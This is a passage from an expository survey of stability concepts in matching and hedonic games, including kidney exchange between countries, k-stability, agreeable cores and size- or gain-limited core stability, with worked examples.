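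It also means that if any core stable matching exists, there is one that treats the most patients possible, so requiring stability doesn't reduce the number of transplants. The same is true of strict core stability. In exchanges between individual patients, stability could reduce the number of transplants because patients preferred some kidneys to others, whereas these countries only count how many patients they treat.

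With two countries, a core stable matching always exists, as Raphaël Collette proved in a master's thesis. One can start with the best each country can do alone, then look for plans that help both until there are none. With three or more countries, the answer depends on how many patients each has and which swaps are possible:

| Restriction | Checking either kind of stability | Deciding whether a core stable matching exists | Deciding whether a strictly core stable one exists |
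|---|---|---|---|
| fixed number of countries | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| at most two patients each | polynomial time | always exists | polynomial time |
| at most three patients each, bipartite graph | coNP-complete | always exists | coNP-hard |
| at most seven patients each | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Csáji and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Core Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* that a core stable matching always exists when the graph is bipartite, meaning that the patients fall into two classes and can swap only with someone from the other class. The hardness proof for countries with up to seven patients uses copies of Jankó's example. Each copy represents a clause and is unstable unless at least one of its patients swaps with someone outside the copy, which is possible only if the clause is true.

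Csáji and Nguyen also study letting the organiser add altruistic donors, who give a kidney without needing one for a patient of their own. One such donor is enough to stabilise Jankó's example. A plan can then treat 17 patients, five from one country and six from each of the other two. Two countries could both do better on their own only by treating at least 13 patients between them, but without the organiser's donor they can treat only 12. In the worst case, the number of extra donors needed grows in proportion to the number of patients.

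Simulations suggest that such cases are rare. Csáji and Nguyen divided pools of 100, 200 and 500 patients among 5 to 30 organisations, and their method found a core stable plan without an altruistic donor in all but one of 300 cases. They tested only coalitions of up to four organisations. This is enough when there are five organisations, because the plans treat as many patients as possible and so all five cannot gain together. With ten or more, larger coalitions might block.

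### If countries could share their gains

The game first appeared in a version with transferable utility, which lets a coalition divide its total gain among its members in any way. Benedek and colleagues define the value v(S) of a coalition S as the greatest total value of the swaps it can make on its own. An allocation x divides v(N), the value for all the countries together, and is in the core if

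Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summed over every i in S, for every coalition S.

If value is the number of transplants, X and Y in the first example can achieve the full value of 4 without Z, so every core allocation gives Z nothing. Without transfers, the plan that treats z1 and both of X's patients is core stable, because Y cannot compensate X for changing partners.

As in the version without transfers, checking whether an allocation is in the core takes polynomial time if no country has more than two patients, and is coNP-complete if countries can have three. But with transfers, the core can be empty even if each country has only one patient. For example, if any two of three such patients can swap, each pair can achieve a value of 2. All three together can also achieve at most 2, and no way of dividing that among them gives every pair at least 2.

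Csáji and colleagues consider the version without transfers more natural, because a country cannot hand over a transplant that one of its patients has received. But a country can receive credit toward later rounds. In the system Benedek and colleagues study, each country has a target number of transplants for each round. From the plans with the highest total value, the organiser chooses one that comes close to these targets, then adds any shortfall to the country's next target. A country that receives fewer transplants than its target must trust that the programme will last long enough to make up the difference.

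## Deviations by at least k agents, and what a group may take from outsiders

Countries that leave an exchange programme together can use only their own patients. The core restricts every coalition in this way, since a coalition must manage with what its members control. Aziz, Csáji and Cseh (2025), in *Computational Complexity of k-stable Matchings*, drop this restriction and count only how many agents gain. They call a matching M k-stable if no other matching M′ satisfies

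|{i : M′(i) ≻ᵢ M(i)}| ≥ k.

A deviation needs at least k agents who prefer M′, but these agents may take houses or partners from anyone else, however much the others lose.

Suppose five people each own a house and all rank the houses in the same order, from house 1 (best) to house 5 (worst). In any trade, whoever gives up the best house involved gets a worse one, so keeping their own houses is core stable. But if the owner of house 1 moved to house 5, the other four could each move up one place, so the assignment is not 4-stable. It is 5-stable because the owner of house 1 can't gain.

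Conversely, a k-stable matching may not be core stable, because a strongly blocking coalition can have fewer than k members. A coalition of at least k agents can't block it, because if all its members could gain by using only what they control, carrying out their plan would produce a matching that at least k agents prefer, which k-stability rules out.

The owner of house 1 would never agree to move to house 5, so the other four need some way to force the change, such as a vote. Thakur (2021), in *Combining Social Choice and Matching Theory to Understand Institutional Stability*, asks whether legislators on committees, executives in roles and workers in teams would vote to replace their present allocation. Aziz and colleagues imagine a protest instead. If many people could gain at once, they might press the organiser for a change without knowing or caring that it would hurt others.

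### From one agent to all of them

Every k-stable matching is also (k + 1)-stable, so the condition gets easier to satisfy as k grows. Three points on this scale have names or simple descriptions:

| k | A matching is k-stable if … |
|---|---|
| 1 | everyone has their first choice |
| smallest whole number above n/2 | no other matching is better for more than half the agents (majority stability) |
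| n | no other matching is better for everyone (weak Pareto optimality) |

Thakur introduced majority stability. It resembles popularity, an older idea from Gärdenfors (1975), but popularity also counts the agents who oppose a change. A matching M is popular if, for every other matching M′, at least as many agents prefer M to M′ as prefer M′ to M. A popular matching is always majority stable, because if more than half the agents preferred M′ to M, fewer than half could prefer M, and M would not be popular.

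The converse fails, because an assignment can be majority stable without being popular. Suppose seven people need houses. Four of them each want a particular house that nobody else wants, and the other three all rank the remaining houses in the order A, B, C. If everyone has a house, then however the three share theirs, the people in B and C can move to A and B while the person in A moves to C. Two gain and one loses, so no popular assignment exists. But at most two people can gain at once, and a majority would be four, so the assignment is majority stable.

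Thakur (2022) pairs these ideas with voting rules: popularity with plurality, majority stability with majority, and Pareto efficiency with unanimity. His simulations suggest that even a slight correlation between people's preferences can prevent a popular matching from existing, while majority stability is much more robust. The seven-person example shows why popularity is so fragile, since competition among only three of the people is enough to rule it out. But a majority stable matching doesn't always exist either. When all five house owners had the same ranking, four of them could gain at once however the houses were shared out.

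Some researchers measure how far a matching is from being popular by its unpopularity margin, the most by which the people who gain from a change can outnumber those who lose. Aziz and colleagues accept that this is a better measure of how hard a matching is to defeat in a vote. But it does not measure how many people have a reason to complain. If a change would benefit fifty people out of a hundred and harm the other fifty, it adds nothing to the margin. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) describes another relaxation of popularity, semi-popularity, which allows a matching to lose up to half of its majority comparisons with other matchings.

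### Checking an assignment of houses

An assignment of houses can be checked with what Aziz and colleagues call the improvement graph, which has an edge from each agent to every house the agent prefers to their present one. A matching in this graph is a set of edges in which no two share an agent or a house. A matching gives each of its agents a better house, so the assignment is k-stable exactly when the largest matching has fewer than k edges.

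The envy graph for house exchange has the same arrows, except that each leads to the owner of a house instead of the house. A strong block requires a cycle of arrows, because anyone who takes a house must also bring one. A deviation by k agents requires only k arrows that start from different agents and lead to different houses.

For example, suppose six people live in houses A to F.

| Person | Present house | Houses this person prefers |
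|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | A, B |
| 4 | D | A |
| 5 | E | B, C |
| 6 | F | B |

We might start by giving A to person 3 and B to person 5. Nobody else can now gain directly, since 2 and 4 want only A, and 6 wants only B. But person 5 also likes C, so 5 can take C and leave B for 6, and three people gain. Algorithms for finding a largest matching look for chains of switches like this one until none are left.

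Five people would like to move, but only to houses A, B and C, so no matching here can have more than three edges. Because three people can gain at once but four cannot, the assignment is 4-stable, and therefore majority stable, but not 3-stable.

If person 6 also preferred D to F, persons 2, 3, 5 and 6 could take A, B, C and D, so four of the six would gain. Persons 1 and 4 would be left with E and F, which they both like less than what they have now.

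The list of wanted houses in the original example is a short proof that no four people can gain. Kőnig's theorem guarantees a similar proof whenever an assignment is k-stable. It states that, in a graph linking people to the houses they want, the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest set of people and houses that includes at least one end of every edge has members. Listing such a set with fewer than k members therefore proves k-stability.

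Thakur had already shown that a linear program can check majority stability for houses in polynomial time. The improvement graph is simpler and works for every k. With n agents and m acceptable pairs of an agent and a house, finding a largest matching takes on the order of √n · m steps. For a thousand people who each rank a thousand houses, this is about 32 million steps.

### Checking couples and roommates

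In the marriage and roommates models, k-stability can be checked by giving each possible pair a weight of 0, 1 or 2, equal to the number of its members who prefer the other to their present partner. The matching is k-stable exactly when no set of pairs with no members in common has a total weight of k or more. A standard algorithm finds the maximum total weight in O(n³) steps, even if preferences contain ties.

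Take Gale and Shapley's example again, with α married to A, β to C and γ to B. The weights are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| β | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| γ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The heaviest matching pairs α with C, β with B and γ with A, for a total weight of 4. So four of the six people can gain at once, and the original matching is not majority stable. The earlier scan found only one blocking pair, γ and A. The other two gainers, β and C, are matched with B and α, who both go from their first choice to their last.

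In the stable matching, where everyone has their second choice, no pair has a weight of 2, because such a pair would block it. Six people can form at most three couples, so at most three can gain. More generally, if a matching of n people is stable, each couple in another matching contains at most one person who gains, so at most n/2 people gain. Every stable matching is therefore majority stable, and so is every weakly stable one if preferences contain ties. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* notes, however, that a popular matching may not exist when there are ties.

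### How large k must be

Whether a k-stable matching always exists depends on the ratio of k to the total number of agents, and the threshold differs between the three models.

| Model | A k-stable matching always exists if … | Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete if k = cn and … |
|---|---|---|
| houses | k = n | 0 < c < 1 |
| marriage | k > n/2 | c < 1/2 |
| roommates | k > 5n/6 | c < 2/3 |

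When houses are allocated, giving one person their favourite prevents a deviation by all n people, because that person cannot gain. No stronger guarantee is always possible, because if n people rank n houses identically, n − 1 of them can always get a house they prefer, as the five house owners could.

The threshold for marriage can't be lower either. The six people in Gale and Shapley's example can all marry in six ways, and in each, at least three of them could gain at once. Leaving people single only gives them more reason to want a change, so no matching of these six people is 3-stable.

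The proof that houses are hard uses exact cover by 3-sets. Suppose there are six elements and six triples, with each element in three of the triples. Every element and every triple gets a house:

1. Two people want each element's house and accept nothing else, so at least one of them always envies whoever has it.
2. One person wants each triple's house and accepts nothing else.
3. Three more people would accept a triple's house, but each prefers the house of a different element in that triple.

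A triple's house is unenvied only if its occupant is the person who accepts no other house and the other three people all have the element houses they prefer. This can hold for two triples at once only if they don't overlap. If two triples cover all six elements, some assignment leaves ten envied houses, six for elements and four for triples. Otherwise, every assignment leaves at least eleven. Each envied house can go to a different person who wants it, so an 11-stable assignment exists exactly when there is an exact cover.

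This example has 36 people, so 11 is well short of a majority. Adding 16 groups of three people, each with three houses that the group ranks identically, turns it into a question about majority stability. Two people in each group can always gain. There are now 84 people, and the best assignment lets exactly 42 of them gain if there is an exact cover, and at least 43 if there isn't.

For roommates, k must be more than 2n/3, because among three people like Ana, Ben and Cleo, two can always gain. The bound of 5n/6 comes from Tan's stable partitions, which exist in every roommates problem. A stable partition divides the agents into pairs, single agents and cycles in which each agent prefers the next agent to the previous one. No two agents both prefer each other to the worse of their own neighbours in the partition.

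Leaving one agent out of each odd cycle and pairing up neighbours among the rest gives a matching. Two agents can then both gain by pairing up only if at least one of them was left out. Every odd cycle has at least three members, so at most n/3 agents were left out. Any other matching has at most n/2 pairs, and both agents gain in at most n/3 of them. At most one agent gains in each of the other n/6 pairs, so at most 2n/3 + n/6 = 5n/6 agents gain.

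The range between 2n/3 and 5n/6 remains open. With twelve people, an 8-stable matching may not exist and an 11-stable one always does, but the general bounds don't settle 9 or 10. Aziz and colleagues searched hard for a case in this range that has no k-stable matching, but found none. They conjecture that the problem can be solved in polynomial time in this range, and the conjecture still seems to be open.

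If k is a fixed number instead of a fraction of n, deciding whether a k-stable matching exists takes polynomial time in all three models. For couples and roommates, if a k-stable matching exists, we can remove at most 2k − 2 pairs from some such matching so that everyone left is matched with their favourite among those left. The algorithm tries every set of at most 2k − 2 pairs, matches the remaining people with their favourites among themselves if it can, and checks whether the whole matching is k-stable. This takes on the order of kn⁴ᵏ⁻² steps, which grows with the tenth power of n even for k = 3, so the method is practical only for very small cases.

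Simple preferences make majority stability easier to achieve. If people only sort houses into acceptable and unacceptable ones, any assignment that gives as many people as possible an acceptable house is majority stable. If at least half already have one, at most half can gain. If fewer do, no majority can gain because no other assignment gives a majority an acceptable house. When people in marriage or roommate matching sort partners in the same way, at most n/3 of the n people can gain from replacing a largest possible matching with another.

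Even where no threshold guarantees stability, the check can measure how well a real assignment does. Aziz and colleagues suggest checking, after a round of college admissions, how many students could get into a better college in some other matching. They expect the share to be small but leave testing this to future simulations.

### Respecting earlier contracts

Employees and athletes may have contracts that prevent them from leaving without permission. *Matching With Pre-Existing Binding Agreements* therefore gives coalitions less freedom than the core does. Write μ₀ for the initial match, which records who already has a contract with whom. A coalition C is *agreeable* if

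μ₀(C) = C,

so anyone in the coalition who has a contract must bring the other party along. The *agreeable core* contains the matches that leave everyone at least as well off as their initial contract and that no agreeable coalition blocks. A block here is a weak one, because a coalition will often include people who keep the same partner.

In the paper's example, worker 1 has a contract with firm A, worker 2 with B and worker 4 with D. Worker 3 and firm C are free.

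| Worker | Ranking | Firm | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C, D | A | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | B | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | C | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | D | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Worker 3 and firm A are each other's first choice, so they block any match that separates them. But if they pair up, workers 1 and 2 can't both have a firm as good as their current one. So no match can both honour the contracts and be core stable in the sense that ignores contracts.

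Now suppose workers 1 and 2 exchange firms, worker 3 joins C and worker 4 stays at D. Worker 3 and firm A would still like to pair up, but A needs permission from worker 1. Worker 1 will agree only if he can still go to B, and B needs permission from worker 2. Worker 2 will refuse because he would lose A. He can refuse any plan that leaves him worse off than in the proposed match, even if it gives him something better than his old contract.

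If instead worker 3 joins D and worker 4 joins C, worker 3 and firm C block. Both are free, so they need nobody's permission. Worker 4 would lose his place at C, but his contract is with D, so they don't need his consent. The match in which worker 3 joins C is the only one in the agreeable core.

The coalition condition resembles the rule for house exchanges, where members can use only the houses they initially owned. In group activities, a coalition must include an activity's current participants. The coalition condition differs from that rule because it protects people with earlier contracts, but not those who would gain a partner in the match under test.

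A graph can replace the search through coalitions. It has an arrow from each firm to the worker it has under contract, and arrows from each worker to his firm in the proposed match and to every firm with which he would form a blocking pair. An agreeable coalition blocks exactly when the graph contains a path that includes at least one blocking pair and either returns to its start or runs from a free worker to a free firm. Similar endings are allowed where somebody would become single. In the example, the arrow from worker 3 to firm A leads to 1, B, 2 and back to A, and never reaches a free firm or returns to worker 3. The check takes time linear in the number of arrows.

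The agreeable core always contains at least one match, and a method called Propose-Exchange finds one in two stages. The first is a form of deferred acceptance:

1. Free workers propose. A worker with a contract starts proposing only when his own firm has received an offer it prefers to him.
2. A firm must take its own worker back if he proposes to it.

In the example, worker 3 proposes to A, which releases worker 1. Worker 1 then tries B, which releases worker 2. A rejects worker 2, so he returns to B. Worker 1 must then return to A, and worker 3 ends up at C. In the second stage, workers who still have their original firms exchange them in trading cycles, as long as no firm ends up worse off. Workers 1 and 2 swap firms in this stage.

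If nobody has a contract at the start, every coalition is agreeable and the agreeable core consists of the ordinary stable matchings. If the initial match is Pareto efficient, it is the only match in the agreeable core. Organisers can also use artificial contracts to protect participants. For example, giving a hospital an artificial contract with one resident guarantees that it will get a resident.

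### When outsiders' groups matter

So far, what happens to the people a coalition leaves behind has mattered to it only when they can withhold permission. This changes if agents care how everyone else is grouped. Players in a sports league, for instance, care about the strength of rival teams as well as their own. In *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025) therefore let each agent rank whole partitions.

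To decide whether a move is worthwhile, a coalition must now predict what outsiders will do. Under the paper's *myopic* rule, a coalition C blocks π by switching to π′ if

- no member of C is worse off in π′ and at least one is better off,
- everyone whom the members leave behind ends up alone, and
- every group that had no member in C stays together.

These are again weak blocks. In one example, four agents have these preferences, with every other partition ranked lower:

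| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | {1, 3}, {2, 4} | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {2}, {4} |
| 2 and 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {2, 4} | {1, 3}, {2}, {4} |

Suppose the partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and agents 1 and 3 want to pair up only if agents 2 and 4 then pair up too. Under the myopic rule, 2 and 4 end up alone. Agents 1 and 3 rank that outcome third and the current partition second, so they stay, and the partition is in the core. If the definition allows the abandoned agents to regroup, {1, 3} blocks.

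The myopic rule seems too cautious here, because agents 2 and 4 would both rather be together than alone once the others have left. Bonifacio and colleagues also define *prudent* blocking, where members expect the worst arrangement of outsiders, and *optimistic* blocking, where they expect the best. Here, {1, 3} blocks only if its members are optimistic.

Stability can also depend on whether a coalition may form several new groups or only one. In a hedonic game, if a coalition gains by splitting into several groups, each group could move without the others. With externalities, a group may need the others to move too. In another of the paper's examples, six agents start in the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Agents 3, 4, 5 and 6 would all gain by changing to {3, 6} and {4, 5}, but neither new pair wants to form alone, because that would leave the other two agents single. No partition in this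 example is stable if coalitions may form several groups at once, but four are stable if each coalition must form a single group.

If agents rank every partition, checking for coalitions that form a single group is quick compared with reading the rankings. The myopic rule gives exactly one new partition for each coalition, and with ten or more agents there are far fewer coalitions than partitions.

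Predictions about how outsiders will react don't matter if agents care about their own group first and about other groups only to break ties. An agent then decides whether to join a new group by comparing it with the current one, whatever outsiders do. But small exceptions to such preferences can change which partitions are stable. In a five-agent example, agents 1 and 2 block {1, 5}, {2}, {3, 4} by pairing up, which produces {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}. If agent 2 swaps only these two partitions in his ranking, he prefers to stay alone while 1 and 5 are together, and the original partition becomes stable.

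## Limiting the size of the group or the gain it needs

Other researchers ignore large groups, or groups whose members would gain only a little, whereas k-stability ignores small groups. In *Relaxed Core Stability in Fractional Hedonic Games* (2021), Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli argue that members of a large group have to coordinate before they can leave, and that a tiny gain may not make moving worthwhile.

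Their case study is the fractional hedonic game, in which agent i's utility in a group S is

uᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) Σ vᵢ(j), summed over every j in S other than i.

Agent i gets the total value it assigns to the other members, divided by the size of the group, counting i. An agent alone gets 0, and two agents who value each other at 2 get 1 each.

### Why size matters in these games

*Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) compares additive preferences, which sum the values a person assigns to the other members of a group, with fractional preferences, which divide that sum by the size of the group. Suppose six people form two triangles of friends, and each also has one friend in the other triangle. A friend is worth 1 and anyone else 0. Under fractional preferences, everyone gets 2/3 in a triangle but only 3/6 if all six form one group, so the two triangles are core stable.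 Under additive preferences they are not, because everyone would rather have three friends in the larger group than two in a triangle.

Dividing by group size suits people who care about proportions, such as politicians who want a party with a large share of like-minded members. In another example, bakers and millers choose where to set up shop. Bakers want many millers nearby and few rival bakers, and millers want the reverse. Putting everyone in one place is strictly core stable, because a group with a larger share of millers would hurt its millers, and a group with a larger share of bakers would hurt its bakers.

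Other fractional games have no core stable partition. Aziz and colleagues give one example with 15 agents and mutual, non-negative values, and another with 40 agents whose values are all 0 or 1. As with additive preferences, checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete.

### A limit on size and a limit on gain

Fanelli and colleagues weaken core stability in two ways:

- A partition π is *q-size core stable* if no coalition of at most q agents strongly blocks it.
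- It is *k-improvement core stable* if no coalition S satisfies uᵢ(S) > k · uᵢ(π(i)) for every i in S.

Here k is a factor of at least 1, not a number of agents. Setting q = n or k = 1 gives ordinary core stability.

Suppose a, b, c and d sit in a circle. Neighbours are worth 2 to each other, and people sitting opposite are worth 1. At present each of the four is in a pair with a partner from outside the circle, who is also worth 2. All other values are 0, so all eight people have a utility of 1. The partners can't do better, because each values only one person and already has that person to themselves. That leaves coalitions within the circle:

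| Coalition | Utilities | Does it strongly block? |
|---|---|---|
| two neighbours | 1 and 1 | no |
| two people sitting opposite | 1/2 and 1/2 | no |
| any three | 4/3, 1 and 1 | no |
| all four | 5/4 each | yes |

The partition is therefore 3-size core stable but not core stable. It is also 5/4-improvement core stable, because no coalition gives all its members more than 5/4 of what they have. It would fail the size condition with q = 4 and the improvement condition with k = 1.2.

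Demeulemeester and Peters use circles like this for every q. If q + 1 people sit in a circle with the same values, any smaller group includes someone who has at most one neighbour in it and so doesn't gain. If all q + 1 leave together, they all gain by a factor of (q + 2)/(q + 1). With thirty people, a search through all groups of up to 29 would find nothing, although all thirty could gain about 3% by leaving together.

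A partition can also pass the gain test and fail the size test. If two people could each go from 1 to 1.05 by pairing up, they would block it under any size limit that allows pairs, but not under a gain requirement of k = 1.1.

### Counting the small groups

As with capped trading cycles, a fixed q lets a computer try every permitted coalition in polynomial time. Their number grows roughly with the qth power of n, which matters a great deal in practice:

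| Largest coalition tested | 30 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 465 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 4,525 | 166,750 | 167 million |
| 5 | 174,436 | 79 million | 8.3 trillion |
| 10 | 53 million | 19 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| no limit | 1.1 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |

A computer that tests a million coalitions a second would take about 80 seconds to check every group of up to five among a hundred agents, but about seven months to check every group of up to ten.

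Chen and colleagues could derive a limit on coalition size from the sizes of the current groups, but here the limit has to be assumed. A limit on gain doesn't shorten the list of coalitions to check, since coalitions of every size still count.

### When a stable partition exists

Fanelli and colleagues assume that values are mutual and never negative. Under that assumption, pairing the two people who value each other most, then repeating this among those left, gives a partition that passes a weak version of both tests. If the first pair are worth v to each other, each gets v/2. Nobody is worth more than v to either of them, so even a group of all n people could give them at most v(n − 1)/n each. They can therefore gain by a factor of at most 2(1 − 1/n). The same argument applies to the next pair in any group that excludes the first pair, and so on.

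Another way to reach a 2-size core stable partition is to start with everyone alone and let pairs deviate until no pair wants to. The cycle of Ana, Ben and Cleo can't occur here. Both members of a pair get the same utility, so a new pair is always worth more than any pair it breaks up.

If all values are 0 or 1, deviations by coalitions of up to three also come to an end. Three mutual friends get 2/3 each, the most anyone can have in a group that small, so they stay together. Every other deviation either increases the number of groups of friends or turns a pair into a chain of three, in which the middle person is friends with both others. These deviations can happen only a polynomial number of times.

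| Values | Limit on size | Limit on gain |
|---|---|---|
| mutual, not negative | a stable partition always exists for q = 2 | always for k ≥ 2(1 − 1/n) |
| mutual, 0 or 1 | always for q ≤ 3 | always for k ≥ 3/2 |
| a known game with values 0 or 1 | none for q ≥ 11 | none for k ≤ 100/99 |

For values of 0 or 1, Fanelli and colleagues left open what happens with limits from four to ten.

When values are mutual and k ≥ 2, any partition with the highest possible total utility is stable. If every member of a deviating group more than doubled their utility, the group would gain more than its previous total utility. The people left behind would lose at most that previous total, so the utility of everyone combined would rise above its maximum, which is impossible.

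The converse is false, since a stable partition can have a much lower total utility than the best one. Fanelli and colleagues proved that the best total is at most 2k times that of any k-improvement core stable partition, and that this bound can't be improved. Even with k = 1, a core stable partition may have only about half the best total.

### How much a search of small groups can miss

The two limits are connected. Fanelli and colleagues conjectured that every q-size core stable partition is also q/(q − 1)-improvement core stable, and Demeulemeester and Peters proved it. If no group of five or fewer members can block a partition, then no larger group can give all its members a gain of more than 25%. If no group of ten or fewer can block it, the limit on the gain is about 11%.

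The proof for q = 2 starts with any coalition of m agents and a member i whose current utility u is the highest in it. Because no pair blocks and values are mutual, no other member is worth more than 2u to i. Agent i can therefore get at most 2u(m − 1)/m from the coalition, which is less than 2u.

For larger q, Demeulemeester and Peters divide most of the coalition into groups of q − 1, leaving at least one agent over, and choose the groups to maximise a certain total. No leftover agent can value one of these groups at more than q times her present utility, because swapping her for one of its members would then increase the total. A leftover agent therefore gains too little from each group for the coalition as a whole to exceed the bound.

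A more precise version gives a limit for each size m of the blocking coalition:

1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋ / m,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For q = 3, the limit is 5/4 for four agents, which the circle of four reaches, but only 6/5 for five. Suppose again that everyone has a utility of 1, and that people are worth 1 or 2 to each other. Three people who were all worth 2 to each other would block, so a larger group can't contain such a triangle. With four people, everyone can still have two others worth 2. With five, somebody has at most two, and the extra member only makes the group larger.

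The bound isn't known to be exact for every q and m. The smallest open case is q = 5 with ten deviating agents, where the limit is 1.2 and the best example Demeulemeester and Peters found has a factor of 1.156.

Their theorem also covers other ways in which utility can depend on size. An agent's utility is the total value of the others multiplied by α(m), a number that depends only on the size m of the group:

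| Kind of game | α(m) | Largest gain for a coalition of m if no group of up to q blocks |
|---|---|---|
| fractional | 1/m | 1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋ / m |
| modified fractional | 1/(m − 1) | 1, so nobody can block |
| additive | 1 | 1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋ |

In a modified fractional game, an agent's utility is the average value it assigns to the *other* members of its coalition. Checking single agents and pairs is then enough to prove full core stability, by almost the same argument as for q = 2. Suppose no pair blocks, and consider the member of a deviating coalition with the highest current utility, u. That member values nobody else in the coalition at more than u, so its average there can't exceed u. In the circle example, each of the four agents would get 5/3 by leaving together, less than the 2 they get with their current partners.

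Under additive preferences, the limit on members' gains grows with the group's size, m. If a search of groups of up to three finds none that block, it follows only that a group of 21 can't give all its members more than ten times what they have, which is a weak guarantee.

The values must also be mutual. Suppose a values only b, b values only c, and c values only a, each at 300, and all three currently have a utility of 1. No pair blocks, because one of its members would get nothing, but if all three formed a group, each would get 100. Replacing 300 with a larger number makes the gain as large as we like.

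### Letting a small share of coalitions block

Another approach is to count the coalitions that block. Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) argue in *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games* that a partition that passes a size or gain test may still be fragile, because many coalitions could want to leave for a slightly smaller gain or with slightly more members. Their alternative, ε-fractional core stability, only requires the share of coalitions that block to be below ε. In the circle example, one of 255 coalitions blocks, so the partition passes for any ε above 0.4%.

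We can estimate this share by drawing coalitions at random, tossing a coin for each agent to decide whether to include it. If 200 of 10,000 random coalitions block, the share is about 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The margin depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of agents, so we don't need to find every blocking coalition.

Random coalitions are usually large, though. With a hundred agents, 96% of coalitions have between 40 and 60 members, and fewer than one in 10¹⁶ have ten or fewer. A partition could have trillions of blocking groups of up to ten agents and still pass with a tiny ε.

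Fioravanti and colleagues use this in their algorithm for fractional games with values of 0 or 1. The algorithm searches for a partition in which several agents would almost never gain from a random coalition. Each agent is missing from half of all coalitions, so if there are ten such agents, about one coalition in a thousand contains none of them. If an agent is friends with half the population, about half the members of a random coalition will be her friends. A group of just her and two friends gives her 2/3, which few random coalitions can match. If almost everyone is friends with almost everyone else, the algorithm forms one very large group in which some agents are friends with all the others. Only an even larger group could suit those agents better, and few random coalitions are that large.

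The algorithm guarantees that the share of blocking coalitions falls faster than any fixed power of n, but only in enormous games. With the constants in the proof, a game with n agents has n^(1/3)/124 agents of this kind, so it needs almost two billion agents to have ten of them.

The guarantee is far better for anonymous preferences when each agent has a favourite group size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. For a hundred agents, some partition is blocked by at most about one in eight million coalitions. But the method only considers sizes that random coalitions are likely to have, so an agent who wants a group of four may end up in a group of fifty, and might even prefer to be alone. Fioravanti and colleagues acknowledge that their partitions need not be individually rational.

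If coalitions are drawn in another way, for instance with small groups more likely, a low share of blocking coalitions is no longer guaranteed. One can add any number of agents to the 40-agent game that has no core stable partition and still draw mostly from coalitions of the original 40. At least one of these coalitions blocks any given partition, so the chance of drawing a blocking coalition never falls below about one in a trillion, however large the game.

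### Cars with three seats

All these tests limit which coalitions may deviate, but the groups in the partition can have any size. *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (Levinger, Hazon and colleagues, 2024) limits the size of every group. In its example, travellers want to share a vehicle with as many friends as possible, but each vehicle has limited seats. Preferences are additive and friendships are mutual, with no enemies.

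If ten people are all friends with each other and groups can be any size, the best partition is one group of ten, which passes the 3-size test. If they must instead travel in cars with three seats, the best they can do is fill three cars and have one person travel alone. The 3-size test and the test for three-seat cars consider the same 175 coalitions of up to three people, but they apply to different partitions. The three full cars and the lone traveller are core stable, because everyone in a full car already has two friends there, the most a car allows. They are not strictly core stable, because the lone traveller and any two of the others weakly block. No other way of dividing the ten into cars is strictly core stable either, because some car always has a free seat.

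Levinger and colleagues proved that with a limit of three people per car, a core stable partition always exists if all friendships count equally. Their algorithm starts with everyone alone and lets strongly blocking coalitions form one at a time. If three mutual friends form a car, each has as many friends in it as possible, so they never leave. Any other deviation increases the number of friendships within cars by at least one. The process therefore ends after at most one step for each friendship plus one for every three people.

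If some friendships are worth more than others, this argument fails, because three mutual friends may want to leave for friends they like better. Levinger and colleagues found a weighted example in which every way of filling the cars has a strongly blocking group of two or three, and confirmed it with a computer search of every partition. With weighted friendships, deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard for any size limit of at least three. For a fixed limit, checking a given partition still only requires going through the groups within that limit.

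For equal friendships and limits above three, it is unclear whether a core stable partition always exists. Levinger and colleagues tested a limit of five on more than 100 million random networks of thirty people, and a simple search found a core stable partition every time. This is weak evidence that every network has one, because random tests can miss exceptions. Aziz and colleagues describe a simulation in which ten million random fractional games all had a core stable partition, even though fractional games without one are known.

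Groups may also have a minimum size. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hiking expeditions that require groups of four to seven. If one hiker leaves a group of four, the remaining three are too few, so a definition of stability must specify whether this prevents the move. If it does, and any two agents value each other equally, then a stable division, in which no single agent can gain by switching groups, exists whenever the agents can be divided into groups of permitted sizes. If agents may leave a group too small, there may be no stable division, even when every move needs the consent of both groups.

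With limits on group size, there may be no way to divide everyone, as when eight people must form groups of five to seven. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the number of groups. Leaving everyone alone may then not be allowed, so even checking whether everyone can have a group at least as good as being alone is no longer trivial.

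### Which groups could organise

When a size limit applies to all groups, it doesn't exclude any block that could actually form. For example, a fourth traveller can't join a car with three seats, and in some kidney exchanges hospitals can't carry out longer cycles.

A limit on deviating groups is an assumption about how people find each other. It seems reasonable for students looking for housemates, who have to talk to one another and may never discover that a group of nine would suit them all. It is less convincing if someone can contact everybody at once. In the circle example, one message proposing the group of four would be enough to form it, since all four gain. A trade union could send such a message, as could a company with software that searches for such groups.

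A limit on group size is easier to defend when agents need a minimum gain to move. Suppose values are mutual and nobody in a fractional game will move for less than a 25% gain. If no group of up to five agents blocks, the theorem of Demeulemeester and Peters rules out a worthwhile deviation by any larger group, so larger groups don't need to be checked.

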